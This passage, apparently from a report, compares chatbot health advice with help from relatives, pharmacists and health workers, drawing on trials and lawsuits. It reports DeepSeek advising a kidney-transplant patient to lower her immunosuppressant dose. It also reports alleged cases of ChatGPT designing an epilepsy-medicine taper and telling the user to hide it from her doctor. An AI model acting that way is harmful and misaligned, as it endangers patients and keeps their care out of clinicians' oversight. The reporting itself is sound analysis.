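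The comparison may even be too favorable to chatbots. A doctor's son who decides not to follow a guideline has a parent with medical training who will worry if he gets worse. A chatbot can make its user just as confident while providing much less support.

### What a chatbot could take over

Artmann and colleagues write that doctors might help their own parents by advising them on prevention, persuading them to finish a treatment, spotting symptoms early, giving the family doctor useful information, and using contacts to get them to a specialist sooner.

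A chatbot can do a fair amount of this. It can explain prevention in as much detail as the patient wants, suggest what to tell the doctor, and put a discharge letter into plain language, repeating the explanation at any hour if the patient forgets it. Relatives who live far away or get impatient may be happiest to hand over this part of their role.

Spotting symptoms early is harder for a chatbot that waits for questions, because the patient has to mention them. A daughter at Sunday lunch sees that her father is short of breath on the stairs and has left his food, but he may not think either is worth typing. A relative's observations matter most when the patient doesn't know that a symptom is important.

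Phones can do some of the persuading that relatives do. They can remind people to take tablets, and the Swedish researchers suggest phone prompts, along with visits from nurses and community health workers, as cheap ways to copy what medical relatives do. But an alert is easier to ignore than a spouse who keeps asking. *Barriers and facilitators to managing medicines at home post-myocardial infarction*, a review of interview studies with people who had survived heart attacks, reports that reminders and practical help from spouses made it easier for many to keep taking their medicines. Some felt pressured or even offended by them, and a few of these patients might well prefer the phone.

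A chatbot also cannot go along to the clinic, where a relative can describe what the patient forgets, object when the doctor hurries, and remember the instructions. The woman in Lima complained that clinic staff may not attend to older people who come alone.

Relatives can also use the chatbot themselves. Women already ask chatbots about their children and other dependents more often than men do, and a daughter with no medical training who describes her mother's symptoms well may get some of the knowledge that winners of the Dutch lottery gained. She notices the symptoms and insists that her mother get care. The woman in Indonesia who lost her sight in one eye got treatment this way, and a relative using a chatbot seems a better model of a medical relative than a chatbot alone.

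### Viola Zhou's mother

The journalist Viola Zhou has described how her mother used a chatbot on her own. Her mother, aged 57, lives in a small city in eastern China and had a kidney transplant in 2020. Every few months she takes a high-speed train to Hangzhou, stays the night, queues at seven in the morning for a blood test, and sees her specialist in the afternoon for three minutes, or five if she is lucky. She told her daughter that she feels like a schoolgirl waiting for a scolding.

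Zhou's father is a physician, but her parents' marriage had always been distant and they separated. Zhou lives in New York and calls her mother every week or two. Her mother almost never calls, for fear of disturbing her.

In February 2025 her mother began asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about her blood tests, her diet, a numb finger and whether pecans were safe for her. She uploaded scans. It gave long, encouraging replies, and she sometimes spent hours talking to it. In March it suggested she take less of the medicine that keeps her immune system from attacking her transplanted kidney, and she did. She also bought the green tea extract it recommended.

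Zhou showed parts of the conversations to two American kidney specialists. Joel Topf said that one suggested treatment for anaemia could raise the risk of cancer, and that several others were unproven or a "kind of fantasy". Melanie Hoenig thought the advice on food was more or less reasonable, but said DeepSeek had suggested completely wrong blood tests and confused the original illness with a very rare one. When the mother asked how long her kidney would last, DeepSeek answered three to five years, which made her very anxious. Topf would have avoided giving a number of years and talked instead about how many patients like her are on dialysis after a certain time.

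This is a single case of a patient with an unusually complicated condition, using a chatbot that is now almost two years old. Zhou doesn't report that the smaller dose did any damage, and we can't tell from one case how often such advice does. Still, a transplant patient who takes too little of this medicine can lose the kidney. DeepSeek had constantly told the patient to see a doctor, but its detailed answers left her feeling able to treat herself.

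She had reason to keep using DeepSeek. Before it, she had been getting health advice from a search engine known for its medical advertising scandals and from influencers on WeChat, and for many of her questions those were the alternative. She also knew that the chatbot contradicted itself. She told Zhou that she turned to it when she was confused and had nobody she trusted to ask. When Zhou asked why she took her English grammar questions to DeepSeek instead of to her own daughter, she said that Zhou would find her annoying.

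In June a test at a local hospital showed that Zhou's mother had a low white blood cell count. DeepSeek helpfully suggested follow-up tests, and a local doctor agreed and ordered them. Zhou, on the phone from New York, told her mother to see the specialist in Hangzhou as soon as possible. Her mother raised her voice and refused, because the thought of that hospital gave her a headache, but she eventually agreed to go.

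## Who answers for bad advice, and who checks afterwards

Viola Zhou's mother took less of her transplant medicine because DeepSeek suggested it, and two kidney specialists learned of the suggestion only because Zhou showed them the conversations. Probably nobody at the company behind DeepSeek knew her mother had cut the dose, and nobody there was going to call to check on her.

Advisers have a reason to be careful if they lose something when their advice goes wrong, and they can lose something only if somebody finds out.

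| Adviser | What the adviser can lose | How a mistake might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed pharmacist | The licence, or money if a customer sues | A customer complains or comes back worse |
| Community health worker | The post, its pay and the neighbours' good opinion | She lives nearby and may visit again |
| Informal provider or unlicensed seller | Customers | Customers come back, or stop coming |
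| Relative | The family's trust | Relatives see each other or talk |
| Company that makes a chatbot | Money in a lawsuit, and its reputation | The user types it in, or a lawyer or journalist calls |

### Licences, customers and families

A licence keeps a pharmacist careful only where somebody enforces it, and the shop visits described earlier suggest that often nobody does. Pharmacies in Uganda and Tanzania followed the rules on antibiotics only slightly better than the small shops, which rarely asked for a prescription. In the Nigerian census, 87% of medicine shops hadn't registered with the regulator, so it had no registration to withdraw. A customer who wanted to sue would also have to prove what the seller told her, usually with nothing in writing.

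Informal providers and unlicensed sellers depend on people coming back. Economists call medical care a credence good, one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after paying for it. Chen and colleagues, whose trial in a Chinese hospital is discussed below, cite research that lists repeat dealings among the few things that discipline experts in such a market when there is no formal oversight. A village practitioner who has treated the same families for 13 years has something to lose if a child dies in his care.

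Most minor complaints get better by themselves, and patients may credit whatever they took. A steroid can temporarily ease a tuberculosis cough, so a customer who got one may come back grateful. Sellers can therefore gain repeat customers by giving advice that a doctor would consider wrong.

Relatives have the strongest reason to care and often see what happens next, but they answer to nobody outside the family. If the British mother who told her daughter it was cystitis turned out to be wrong, she would feel dreadful, but that wouldn't teach her to recognise the symptoms, and nobody would stop her advising her other daughter.

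Community health workers answer both to the health system and to their neighbours. In Lesotho, for example, villagers elect a lay person, who is accredited after six weeks of training and receives a government stipend of about $40 a month for part-time work (Gerber, Sanchez-Samaniego and colleagues, 2026, *Lay community health worker-led care with mobile decision support for uncontrolled hypertension*). The worker reports to a health facility at monthly meetings and collects medicines there.

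Supervision can backfire. Some Indian community health workers (ASHAs) stopped asking their supervisors questions after the supervisors scolded them, which leaves gaps in their knowledge hidden and uncorrected. Neighbours also can't judge a worker they never see.

### How often people see their health workers, and how far they trust them

Armbruster, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring community engagement and trust in community health workers*, surveyed 1,920 people in rural Haiti, Malawi and Rwanda between June and October 2023. The nonprofit Partners In Health had supported the local health workers in all three places for many years, so contact ought to have been better than usual. Yet 51% of respondents in Haiti and 47% in Rwanda had not dealt with a community health worker in the previous six months, compared with 6% in Malawi.

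Some of the gap comes from how the researchers found people. In Malawi, health workers listed the households the researchers sampled from, and they may have left out families they seldom saw. In Haiti and Rwanda, interviewers approached people in places such as markets and church halls. But the Malawian programme also assigns each household one worker for all its members, sick or well, which gives the worker a reason to visit. Haiti had street violence and roadblocks at the time, which would explain the low contact there. Rwanda was calm, so its figure is harder to explain.

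The survey counted meetings but didn't measure need, so some of the people without contact may have been well. Still, the pattern held across ages and sexes, and the workers didn't seem to be concentrating on a particular group, such as women of childbearing age.

People who had met their worker trusted them a great deal. They answered ten questions about the worker's competence and manners on a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all of the time), averaging 3.6 in Malawi, 3.5 in Rwanda and 3.3 in Haiti. These figures are probably too high for the population as a whole, because the researchers only asked people who had had contact with a worker, and Armbruster and colleagues acknowledge that people who distrust health workers may avoid them. The scale also leaves out confidentiality, a worry for many people in the Nigerian slums.

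People who spent more time with the worker tended to trust them more. In Haiti, each extra hour over six months was associated with a trust score 0.19 points higher, and in Malawi, where most scores were already near the top, 0.03 points higher. Time together may build trust, or people may see more of a worker they already trust. Among people with any contact, the average over six months was only 3.3 hours in Malawi and a little over one hour in each of the other two countries.

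GiveDirectly offered its chatbot in rural Rwanda. If its recipients resemble the Rwandans in this survey, nearly half had no recent contact with the community health worker who is supposed to know the family and return the next week. For them, the argument that a chatbot displaces her is weak. Even allowing for a sample that overstates contact, the argument is much stronger in places like the Malawian district, where most people had seen their worker at least four times.

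### Suing the company

Chatbot companies set rules for themselves. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, as of mid-2025, listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their aims. On medical questions, the models were supposed to give information but not definitive advice, and to refer people to licensed professionals. On mental health, they were not supposed to diagnose or recommend particular treatments. Anthropic has also said that its chatbot, Claude, should add disclaimers, admit uncertainty and direct people to professionals.

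A company can rewrite its guidelines and terms of use at any time. Its disclaimers may send a patient to a doctor, but they also help the company argue afterwards that the patient should have gone. DeepSeek constantly told Zhou's mother to see a doctor, and she changed her dose anyway.

Several Americans are now asking courts to hold companies responsible. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California, claiming that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, which led him to put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to protect people who ask about their health (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

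In a second, worse case, the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle software engineer with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for coming off the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died after following it (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Gueta (2026), writing for the Israeli news site ynet in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), adds that the chatbot allegedly told her to hide the plan from her doctor and continue it even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that its newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, which may well be true and of some help to future patients.

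These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and a court may see the conversations differently. If they are accurate, a doctor who behaved this way would probably lose the right to practise. ChatGPT has no licence for a regulator to take away, so the accusation of unlicensed practice doesn't fit it well. If courts accepted that accusation broadly, companies might stop their chatbots from discussing anyone's treatment, which would most harm people with nobody else to ask.

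One advantage of chatbots over shopkeepers is that they leave a transcript. The Seattle parents can allege something as specific as a tapering schedule, while someone whose chemist sold him a steroid for tuberculosis has no such evidence and may never find out that it was a steroid. But the transcript is useful only to people who can get a lawyer, and a Rwandan farmer whose child dies after bad advice is very unlikely to sue in San Francisco.

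### AB 489, and doctors' avatars in China

California law already barred people from using titles or letters that falsely imply a health care licence. AB 489 extends this ban to companies that develop or deploy AI, whether the false impression comes from their advertising or from how the system works (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 489 (Bonta)*, 2025). Governor Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

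The boards that license each profession enforce the law. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline among the board's options. It also warns psychologists that they must check any AI-generated material they use or risk accusations of negligence. So when a chatbot's advice reaches a patient through a licensed professional, the professional is responsible for it. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), the bill's sponsors were the California Medical Association and SEIU California, a trade union. Both represent people whose work chatbots might take, although the rule itself is hard to object to.

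AB 489 covers who a chatbot appears to be, not the quality of its advice, so a company could comply and still do a lot of damage. A chatbot that says plainly it is a computer program and then designs a schedule for stopping epilepsy medicine would not obviously break the law.

The law is more useful against chatbots that play a character. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented personalities, over bots that posed as psychiatrists, according to *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (Ruttenberg, 2026). David Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and campaigner, wants every state to do the same.

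In *When the Algorithm Starts Seeing the Patient First*, Wang (2026) describes Chinese platforms, such as Ant Afu and WeDoctor, where senior doctors have supplied material to train AI avatars that carry their names. The avatars answer routine questions and pass complicated cases to humans. National policy encourages this sort of service. A 2018 framework gave online consultations, telemedicine and digital prescriptions clearer official recognition, and later guidance identified specific uses of AI for patients and hospitals.

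Ruby Wang, a doctor who writes about Chinese health care, thinks responsibility and control are becoming separated. By the time a patient reaches a human doctor, the platform may have summarised the history and ranked the urgency, but the doctor still answers for the final decision. The patient therefore has somebody to hold responsible, unlike a person asking ChatGPT at home, though this is less reassuring if the doctor has no time to check what the platform did. Wang also asks how much an avatar should do in a doctor's name without the doctor, and leaves the question open. She adds that enforcement may be considerably weaker in rural areas, where people are already most likely to depend on an informal provider.

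### A trial in a Chinese hospital

The possibility of blame may affect what chatbots advise, including to patients who never sue. Chen and colleagues concluded this from a trial at a large public hospital in Sichuan province from 2 June to 3 July 2025. The patients' average age was 45, and 44% were farmers.

The researchers randomly split the hospital's 179 doctors so that patients of two thirds of them might be offered a chatbot and patients of the other third never would be. They then randomly chose half of the 12,498 appointments that patients booked online with the first group of doctors, and those patients received a link to the chatbot about a day before the visit. The chatbot invited patients to describe their symptoms, explained what might be wrong, and reminded them prominently that it didn't replace a doctor. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. It compares patients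 of the same doctor, so differences between doctors can't explain the results.

Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which they had a link. Users were more often young, male and employed. Two thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or a cause.

When the chatbot mentioned antibiotics, it attached a warning 88% of the time, and when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine, 91% of the time. When it mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without any warning 94.5% of the time. Patients brought up medicines in only 11% of their messages and tests in under 9%, while the chatbot raised each subject in nearly 60% of its replies.

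The hospital's records then showed a shift in the direction of the advice. Normally, about 87% of visits ended with a prescription and 23% included a test.

| Change in the share of visits, in percentage points | Patients offered the chatbot | Patients who used it (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 | −27 |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 | −13 |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 | −9 |
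| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 | +16 |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 | −7 |

The right-hand column adjusts for the 17% take-up, using the same kind of correction as the Dutch lottery study. The estimate applies to people who choose to use a chatbot, and they may be more willing than others to question a doctor.

Total spending hardly changed, because patients spent less on medicines and somewhat more on tests. The fall in return visits is only marginally significant. It could mean better treatment or just more confident patients, and the trial didn't measure anyone's health.

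The chatbot seems to have worked by changing what patients said in the consulting room. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own knowledge, and were largely absent among doctors who thought patients should strictly follow instructions. The doctors did not learn new habits. Their patients without the chatbot got the same treatment as patients of the other doctors, and any difference between the two groups of doctors vanished when the trial ended. Three to six months later, patients who had used the chatbot were no less likely than others to get a prescription. They were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test, but this difference was only marginally significant.

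In a survey afterwards, 83% of patients who had the chatbot said they were very satisfied, compared with about 86% of the others, a difference that could be chance. A smaller share also intended to follow the doctor's advice fully (84.5% compared with 90%), and that difference is statistically significant. Only 13% of patients answered, and fewer of those with the chatbot did, so neither comparison is very reliable. In the records, patients with the chatbot bought their medicines and completed their tests as often as everyone else. They also kept their appointments as often, so the chatbot didn't replace the visit. Doctors who had seen patients with the chatbot more often described their patients as clear about their symptoms and easy to talk to, but less often as likely to follow advice.

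### Whether fear of lawsuits explains the advice

Chen and colleagues argue that chatbots discourage medicines and recommend tests freely because their developers are cautious about liability. If a chatbot recommends a drug and the patient reacts badly, the developer may face a claim. If it recommends an unnecessary scan, the patient or the health system pays for it and the developer loses nothing.

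Chen and colleagues checked whether this result was specific to one product by sending the patients' opening messages to six widely used models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. All six recommended tests without a warning at least 92% of the time. For medicines, the rate ranged from 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues reason that medical evidence is the same for every developer, so differences this wide must come from design.

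That is good evidence that developers' choices affect the advice, but weaker evidence about their motives. A developer who cared only about patients might also be cautious about recommending medicines, because a chatbot can't examine anyone and a test is the sensible way to find out more. Traditional Chinese medicine is a special case because its evidence is patchier and, since July 2026, Chinese regulators have refused to renew the registration of products that don't clearly state their risks. The range also partly reflects how the researchers scored answers. GPT-4o often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" something, and they counted this as a recommendation without a warning.

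Other evidence in this report doesn't fit a simple explanation based on fear of lawsuits. In real conversations in four countries, ChatGPT often failed to send people to a professional when it should have, which is odd if its developer fears being sued. When actors told chatbots to behave as doctors, the chatbots recommended many unnecessary medicines. The trial also did not vary the legal risk. A better test would compare the same model's advice before and after a court ruling, provided the developer had changed nothing else.

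Whatever the reason, the chatbot's bias is the opposite of the drug seller's. Someone in Patna with a cough that won't go away needs to be told to get a test and not to take antibiotics, and most of the pharmacists there didn't say that. For a family several hours from a laboratory, though, a test for every complaint would be very expensive.

### Going back to the patient

Gerber and colleagues tested the effect of repeated visits by an adviser. In 103 villages in Lesotho, health workers measured people's blood pressure at home and found 547 adults with readings of 140/90 or higher, with an average age of 62 and three quarters of them women. High blood pressure is a good test of follow-up because people usually can't feel it, so they have little reason to return on their own.

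In a randomly chosen half of the villages, the worker prescribed a pill combining two standard drugs, delivered it, returned to measure blood pressure and raised the dose if necessary. An app on a tablet gave step-by-step instructions from the national guidelines and scheduled the next visit. It followed fixed rules and was not a chatbot. In the other villages, the worker gave advice on healthy living and referred the person to a clinic, then checked after six months whether they had gone. In more than half the villages, reaching the clinic meant crossing a mountain or a river, or travelling over ten kilometres.

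After a year, 58% of people in the villages with home treatment had their blood pressure under control, compared with 48% in the other villages. The researchers counted anyone they couldn't measure as uncontrolled. Among those they measured, the figures were 69% and 55%. The main result is only just distinguishable from chance, so the true benefit could be small.

Most of the difference probably came from getting people to start treatment. Among those who weren't taking medicine at the beginning, 88% in the home-treatment villages started within the year, compared with 37% in the other villages. The visits don't seem to have made people better at taking their medicine once they had started. Among those on treatment, 78% in the home-treatment villages said they had missed no dose in the past four days, compared with 88% in the others, a gap that could be due to chance.

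Return visits also let the workers discover problems. Nine people in the home-treatment villages had swollen ankles, a known side effect, which went away when they changed medicines. Someone who got the same pills from a shop might have stopped taking them instead. Supervisors in Lesotho and data managers in Switzerland could also check the workers, because they could see what the workers had entered in the software.

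This trial tested home prescribing with software as well as repeated contact. Gerber and colleagues cite earlier programmes in which health workers visited but brought no medicines, and these had little or no effect on blood pressure. A chatbot that sent a daily reminder would be closer to those programmes than to this one. There are also doubts about the measurements, because the workers who gave the treatment took the final readings, though the app calculated the averages. The workers received $20 a month on top of their stipend, which a government would have to pay if it wanted the same effort.

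### Whether people see a professional after asking AI

Most people who use chatbots have no health worker visiting them, so it is up to them to get the advice checked. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March. Of those who had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, 58% said they later saw a doctor or other provider. Of those who had asked about their mental health, 42% said they later saw a professional, but this figure comes from only 234 people and has a margin of error of eight percentage points.

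The figures count patients who went on to see somebody else, not advisers who got back in touch. AI didn't necessarily mislead the 42% who saw nobody about their physical health, since many questions don't need a doctor. It also didn't necessarily prompt the visits of the other 58%. Of all the people who had used AI for health, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 28% said they had received test results before they could discuss them with one. Many of those with test results presumably had a visit coming anyway.

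Unchecked advice is a greater concern among younger adults. Of all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not seen a doctor, about twice the share among older adults. Nearly four in ten of the young people who used AI for health said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. So the people who don't get AI's advice checked often have the least access to someone who could check it. A later KFF poll found that few people who get health information from AI or social media try to confirm it with a doctor or another source.

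### PROMPTS, a text service that writes first

In Kenya, the nonprofit Jacaranda Health runs PROMPTS, a free service that texts pregnant women and new mothers and works on the most basic phones. Because it contacts people first, it is a good test of the claim that chatbots can't follow up. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) explains that the service started with appointment reminders, and that women began to write back with questions, such as whether avocados were safe and whether swelling was normal. Nurses answered the questions themselves when there were under 100 a day. There are now 15,000 a day, and software sorts them and answers most.

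According to *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions*, the service began as a checklist that community health workers went through with women after a birth. Jacaranda moved it to text messages because there weren't enough staff for the home visits. Many of these women would not have had a visit even without the messages.

The software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent and puts them in a queue for a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and ring her. Lisa Mushega, who works for a coalition of Kenyan health organisations that includes Jacaranda, told NPR about a mother who wrote in about her unsettled newborn. The reply told her to go to the nearest health facility, and the baby turned out to have jaundice.

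Seven percent of 15,000 questions a day is about 1,050 urgent messages. Jacaranda employs 18 nurses to work around the clock. If each works five eight-hour shifts a week, each has to handle about 80 flagged messages a shift, or one every six minutes, while also checking the quality of the automatic answers. That seems possible only if most of the flagged messages need a short reply and not a phone call.

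The messages that the software doesn't flag are harder to judge. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, who studies AI policy at Virginia Tech, asked NPR what happens if a woman describes something urgent and the system treats it as routine. If, purely for illustration, this happened with one unflagged message in a thousand, 14 women a day would get an automatic answer to an emergency. Jacaranda's nurses audit the answers, which should catch some of these mistakes, but a woman who is bleeding needs the mistake caught within minutes.

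Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, tested the service in a randomised trial at 40 health facilities in eight counties. Staff at half of the facilities invited pregnant women to enrol. Interviewers telephoned the 6,139 women in the trial late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. About 85% of the women asked at the facilities where staff made the invitation reported getting messages with pregnancy advice, compared with 9% at the others.

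The benefits were real but small. The researchers combined the women's answers into six scores, and five improved by 0.06 to 0.09 of a standard deviation, a measure of how much the women's scores varied. Women with the service got 71% of questions about danger signs in pregnancy right, compared with 67% for women without it. They could name 2.0 signs of labour without help, compared with 1.8, and 22% reached the facility less than two hours before giving birth, compared with 25%. They knew no more about danger signs in themselves or the baby after the birth.

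The sixth score, for seeking care when a danger sign appeared, showed no clear improvement. This result matters most for the claim that PROMPTS gets women to hospital in time. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect, and it was certainly too small to detect an effect on deaths or illness. All the results depend on what women said over the phone.

The women were already attending a clinic, and 95% could read English or Swahili easily, so the trial can't show how the service affects women who can't read or who never attend a clinic. The trial ended in August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The software already answered about 86% of questions automatically, but women now use a newer version.

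PROMPTS also checks on the clinics by asking women what happened at their appointments and passing the combined answers to health managers. Jacaranda has learned from these answers that many mothers get blood pressure checks but very few get breast examinations. An ASHA might hear the same complaint from one neighbour, but she would have trouble showing that it was common across the county.

So software can follow up, in this case because an organisation knows each woman's phone number and roughly when her baby is due. Some Chinese platforms also link AI advice to prescriptions, pharmacy deliveries and monitoring at home, according to Wang. Pregnancy suits automated follow-up because, unlike a child's cough, it has a timetable. A chatbot could still message a parent the next morning to ask whether a fever had gone down, which would cost almost nothing, but it would be expensive to employ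 a nurse to ring back if the parent replied that the child wouldn't wake up.

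## Whether health workers give better care with a chatbot's help

In PROMPTS, patients interact with software backed by a nurse. PATH, Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research instead want patients to see a health worker who can consult a chatbot. Chatbots have done very well when experts compare written answers to health workers' questions, but researchers who followed real patients have found benefits that were small or too uncertain to tell from chance.

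### Written answers in Rwanda and Lagos

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues asked 101 Rwandan community health workers to record questions about the kinds of patients they see. The workers first had a day's training in how to describe a patient's symptoms and background, their own view of the problem and what they had done about it. They sent in 7,143 questions in Kinyarwanda over three weeks. Nurses rejected about a fifth because the recording was unclear, the worker hadn't followed the format, or a clinician would have needed more detail. The remaining 5,609 questions were most often about malaria or about mothers and newborn babies.

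Rwandan GPs and senior nurses wrote answers to questions as if they were staffing an advice line, and five language models answered the same questions. Experts rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as whether an answer left out something important. All five models outscored the clinicians on every criterion. Google's Gemini-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, at about 4.5, and Gemini-2 beat the GPs by 0.83 points on average. Meditron-70B, the only one of the five built for medicine, scored lowest of the models, at 3.99.

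The GPs lost points mostly for being brief. They scored 4.02 for leaving out irrelevant material but 3.38 for including everything important. Rutunda and colleagues think the raters favoured the models' longer, more structured answers, but a health worker treating a feverish child might prefer a shorter one.

Asking the questions in Kinyarwanda made Meditron-70B's answers unusable but lowered the other models' scores by only 0.15 points. GiveDirectly's staff, by contrast, found its chatbot unreliable in Kinyarwanda, particularly with voice messages. The results probably differ because linguists listened to the Rwandan recordings and corrected the transcripts before the models received them, while nobody corrects the transcripts of villagers' voice messages.

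Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, recruited 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health extension workers in Lagos. In Nigeria, community health extension workers hold a diploma and often run rural clinics without a doctor. In March 2024, each participant wrote their own answers to 15 real questions from women about pregnancy, newborns, contraception and sexually transmitted infections, first with the sources they normally consult, then again with ChatGPT-3.5.

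Four clinicians rated all 1,080 answers without knowing which were which, and they scored the ones written with ChatGPT higher on all six measures. The typical score for completeness and for empathy rose from 3 to 4 out of 5. Accuracy and safety already scored 4 and improved only slightly. Eight women with no medical training also compared a sample of the answers in pairs. They trusted the ChatGPT version more in 60% of comparisons, and in 70% when an extension worker had written both.

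Everyone wrote the ChatGPT version second, so some of the improvement may come from having already thought about the question. The answers also grew from about 75 words to 120 and needed nearly two more years of schooling to read. The eight women still found them easier to understand, but all eight had finished secondary school and spoke fluent English. Munnee and several colleagues work for mDoc, a Lagos company that sells AI-supported health coaching, and its staff chose the questions from its clients' conversations.

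The extension workers gained most from ChatGPT and also questioned it least. They typically chose "strongly disagree" in response to the statement that they had sometimes disagreed with it, while doctors and nurses were closer to neutral. Workers with the least training have the most to gain from deferring to the chatbot if it is usually right, but they are also the least likely to catch its mistakes.

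Both studies rated text and involved no patients, so nobody had to examine a child, find the medicine, or persuade a father to pay for it. The Delhi practitioners who knew that a cough needed a test but didn't arrange one would have done well in a study like this, because it doesn't test whether workers act on what they know. The Rwandan workers had also learned to put every important detail into a question, which many people in the Oxford trial didn't manage.

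### Two clinics in Kano

The most thorough study with real patients is *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026). It followed 660 visits to 21 community health extension workers with three-year diplomas at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria, from January to May 2025.

A worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a likely diagnosis, tests, medicines and advice. She sent it to a language model through the clinic's computer system, read the comments that came back, and wrote a second plan. She didn't treat the patient or discuss the diagnosis. The patient then told the story again to a physician, who started afresh and provided the care.

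Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, even if no one had ordered them. Usually that evening or the next day, the physician reviewed the results and judged the worker's two plans, labelled A and B, without knowing which one the model had influenced. In the opening weeks, a software fault put the unassisted plan first, so Abaluck and colleagues excluded those visits from the physicians' ratings, which cover about 450 patients.

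The health workers said the tool had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. They reported an error in only 0.5%, though anyone who reported one had to write an explanation. After reading the tool's comments, they changed the medicines in 54% of plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the tests in 33%.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans. In the revised plans, that share fell by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share that left out advice on care fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But useless tests rose from 8 to 10 for every 100 patients. In about half the cases, the physicians thought the two plans would do equal harm. The model may have prevented roughly one of the most dangerous plans for every 100 patients, though this result is only marginally significant.

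The laboratory results, which don't depend on any doctor's opinion, were mixed. After reading the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests, which was useful because it was the dry season and only 2.6% of patients had malaria. They also ordered 27 extra tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and each set found one case. Testing every patient with relevant symptoms found anaemia in 11%, so the model's suggestions identified anaemic patients less well than a simple symptom checklist. The share of patients with the wrong treatment for these three conditions stayed close to 7%.

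In one case, the model's advice to a health worker was to give medicine only after a positive malaria test. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the medicine, and the patient did have malaria.

### Good suggestions and bad ones

A health worker who could tell good advice from bad would benefit even from an unreliable chatbot. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether each change suggested by the clinics' chatbot would move the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The chatbot had suggested 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have moved the plan closer and 35% further away. The effect of the rest was unclear.

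Workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and they followed helpful and unhelpful ones at nearly the same rate. The percentages below are the number of suggestions they followed divided by the number they received.

| What the suggestion concerned | Followed, if it moved the plan towards the physician's | Followed, if it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | 37% | 34% |
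| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History, examination and symptoms | 24% | 23% |

The workers judged suggestions about medicines and advice better than the overall figures suggest. Those figures are close partly because many of the best suggestions were about what to ask or examine, and workers ignored most of those. The patient may no longer have been with them, or they may have thought the medicines mattered more. They still accepted more than a third of the unhelpful suggestions about medicines, and they did little better than chance on suggestions about tests.

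This makes it less reassuring that a human will check the chatbot's recommendations, at least when that person knows less than the chatbot about most subjects. But the measure treats the physician's plan as correct, and some suggestions that moved a plan away from it may have been good.

In case the model was working from poor notes, Abaluck and colleagues also gave it the physician's account of the symptoms in place of the health worker's and asked it to comment on the same plan again. Its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's. Better questioning of patients would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

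### Why two groups of doctors disagreed

Three academic doctors from Kano's university and teaching hospital, who had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, reviewed 59 of the cases on paper. They found an error in 63% of the original plans, and the share was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had treated the same 59 patients found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance.

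Abaluck and colleagues had picked the 59 patients because the physician thought their original plan especially harmful or had rated their two plans very differently. So the academics' ratings can't show how much the model helps an average patient, but they show that two groups of qualified doctors can disagree about the same plans.

Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The model often prompted health workers to address it in patients who had come in about something else. The academics gave a lot of credit for this because untreated high blood pressure can lead to strokes and heart attacks years later. Their longer training may have made them more alert to such risks.

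The physicians, who had met the patients, may have thought that a woman with a fever wanted help with the fever, or that she would never keep taking tablets for a condition she couldn't feel. They may also have been too pessimistic. The trial in Lesotho suggests that both groups had a point, because more people there got their blood pressure under control when a health worker brought the tablets and came back, and a written plan alone doesn't provide the tablets or the visits.

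Reviewers who work from records also can't know what the health worker failed to notice or write down. A language model is very good at making a record look complete and consistent, so reviews based on records will tend to overrate it. The physicians in the clinic don't seem to have been biased against AI, since they rated plans more favourably when they guessed the model had contributed.

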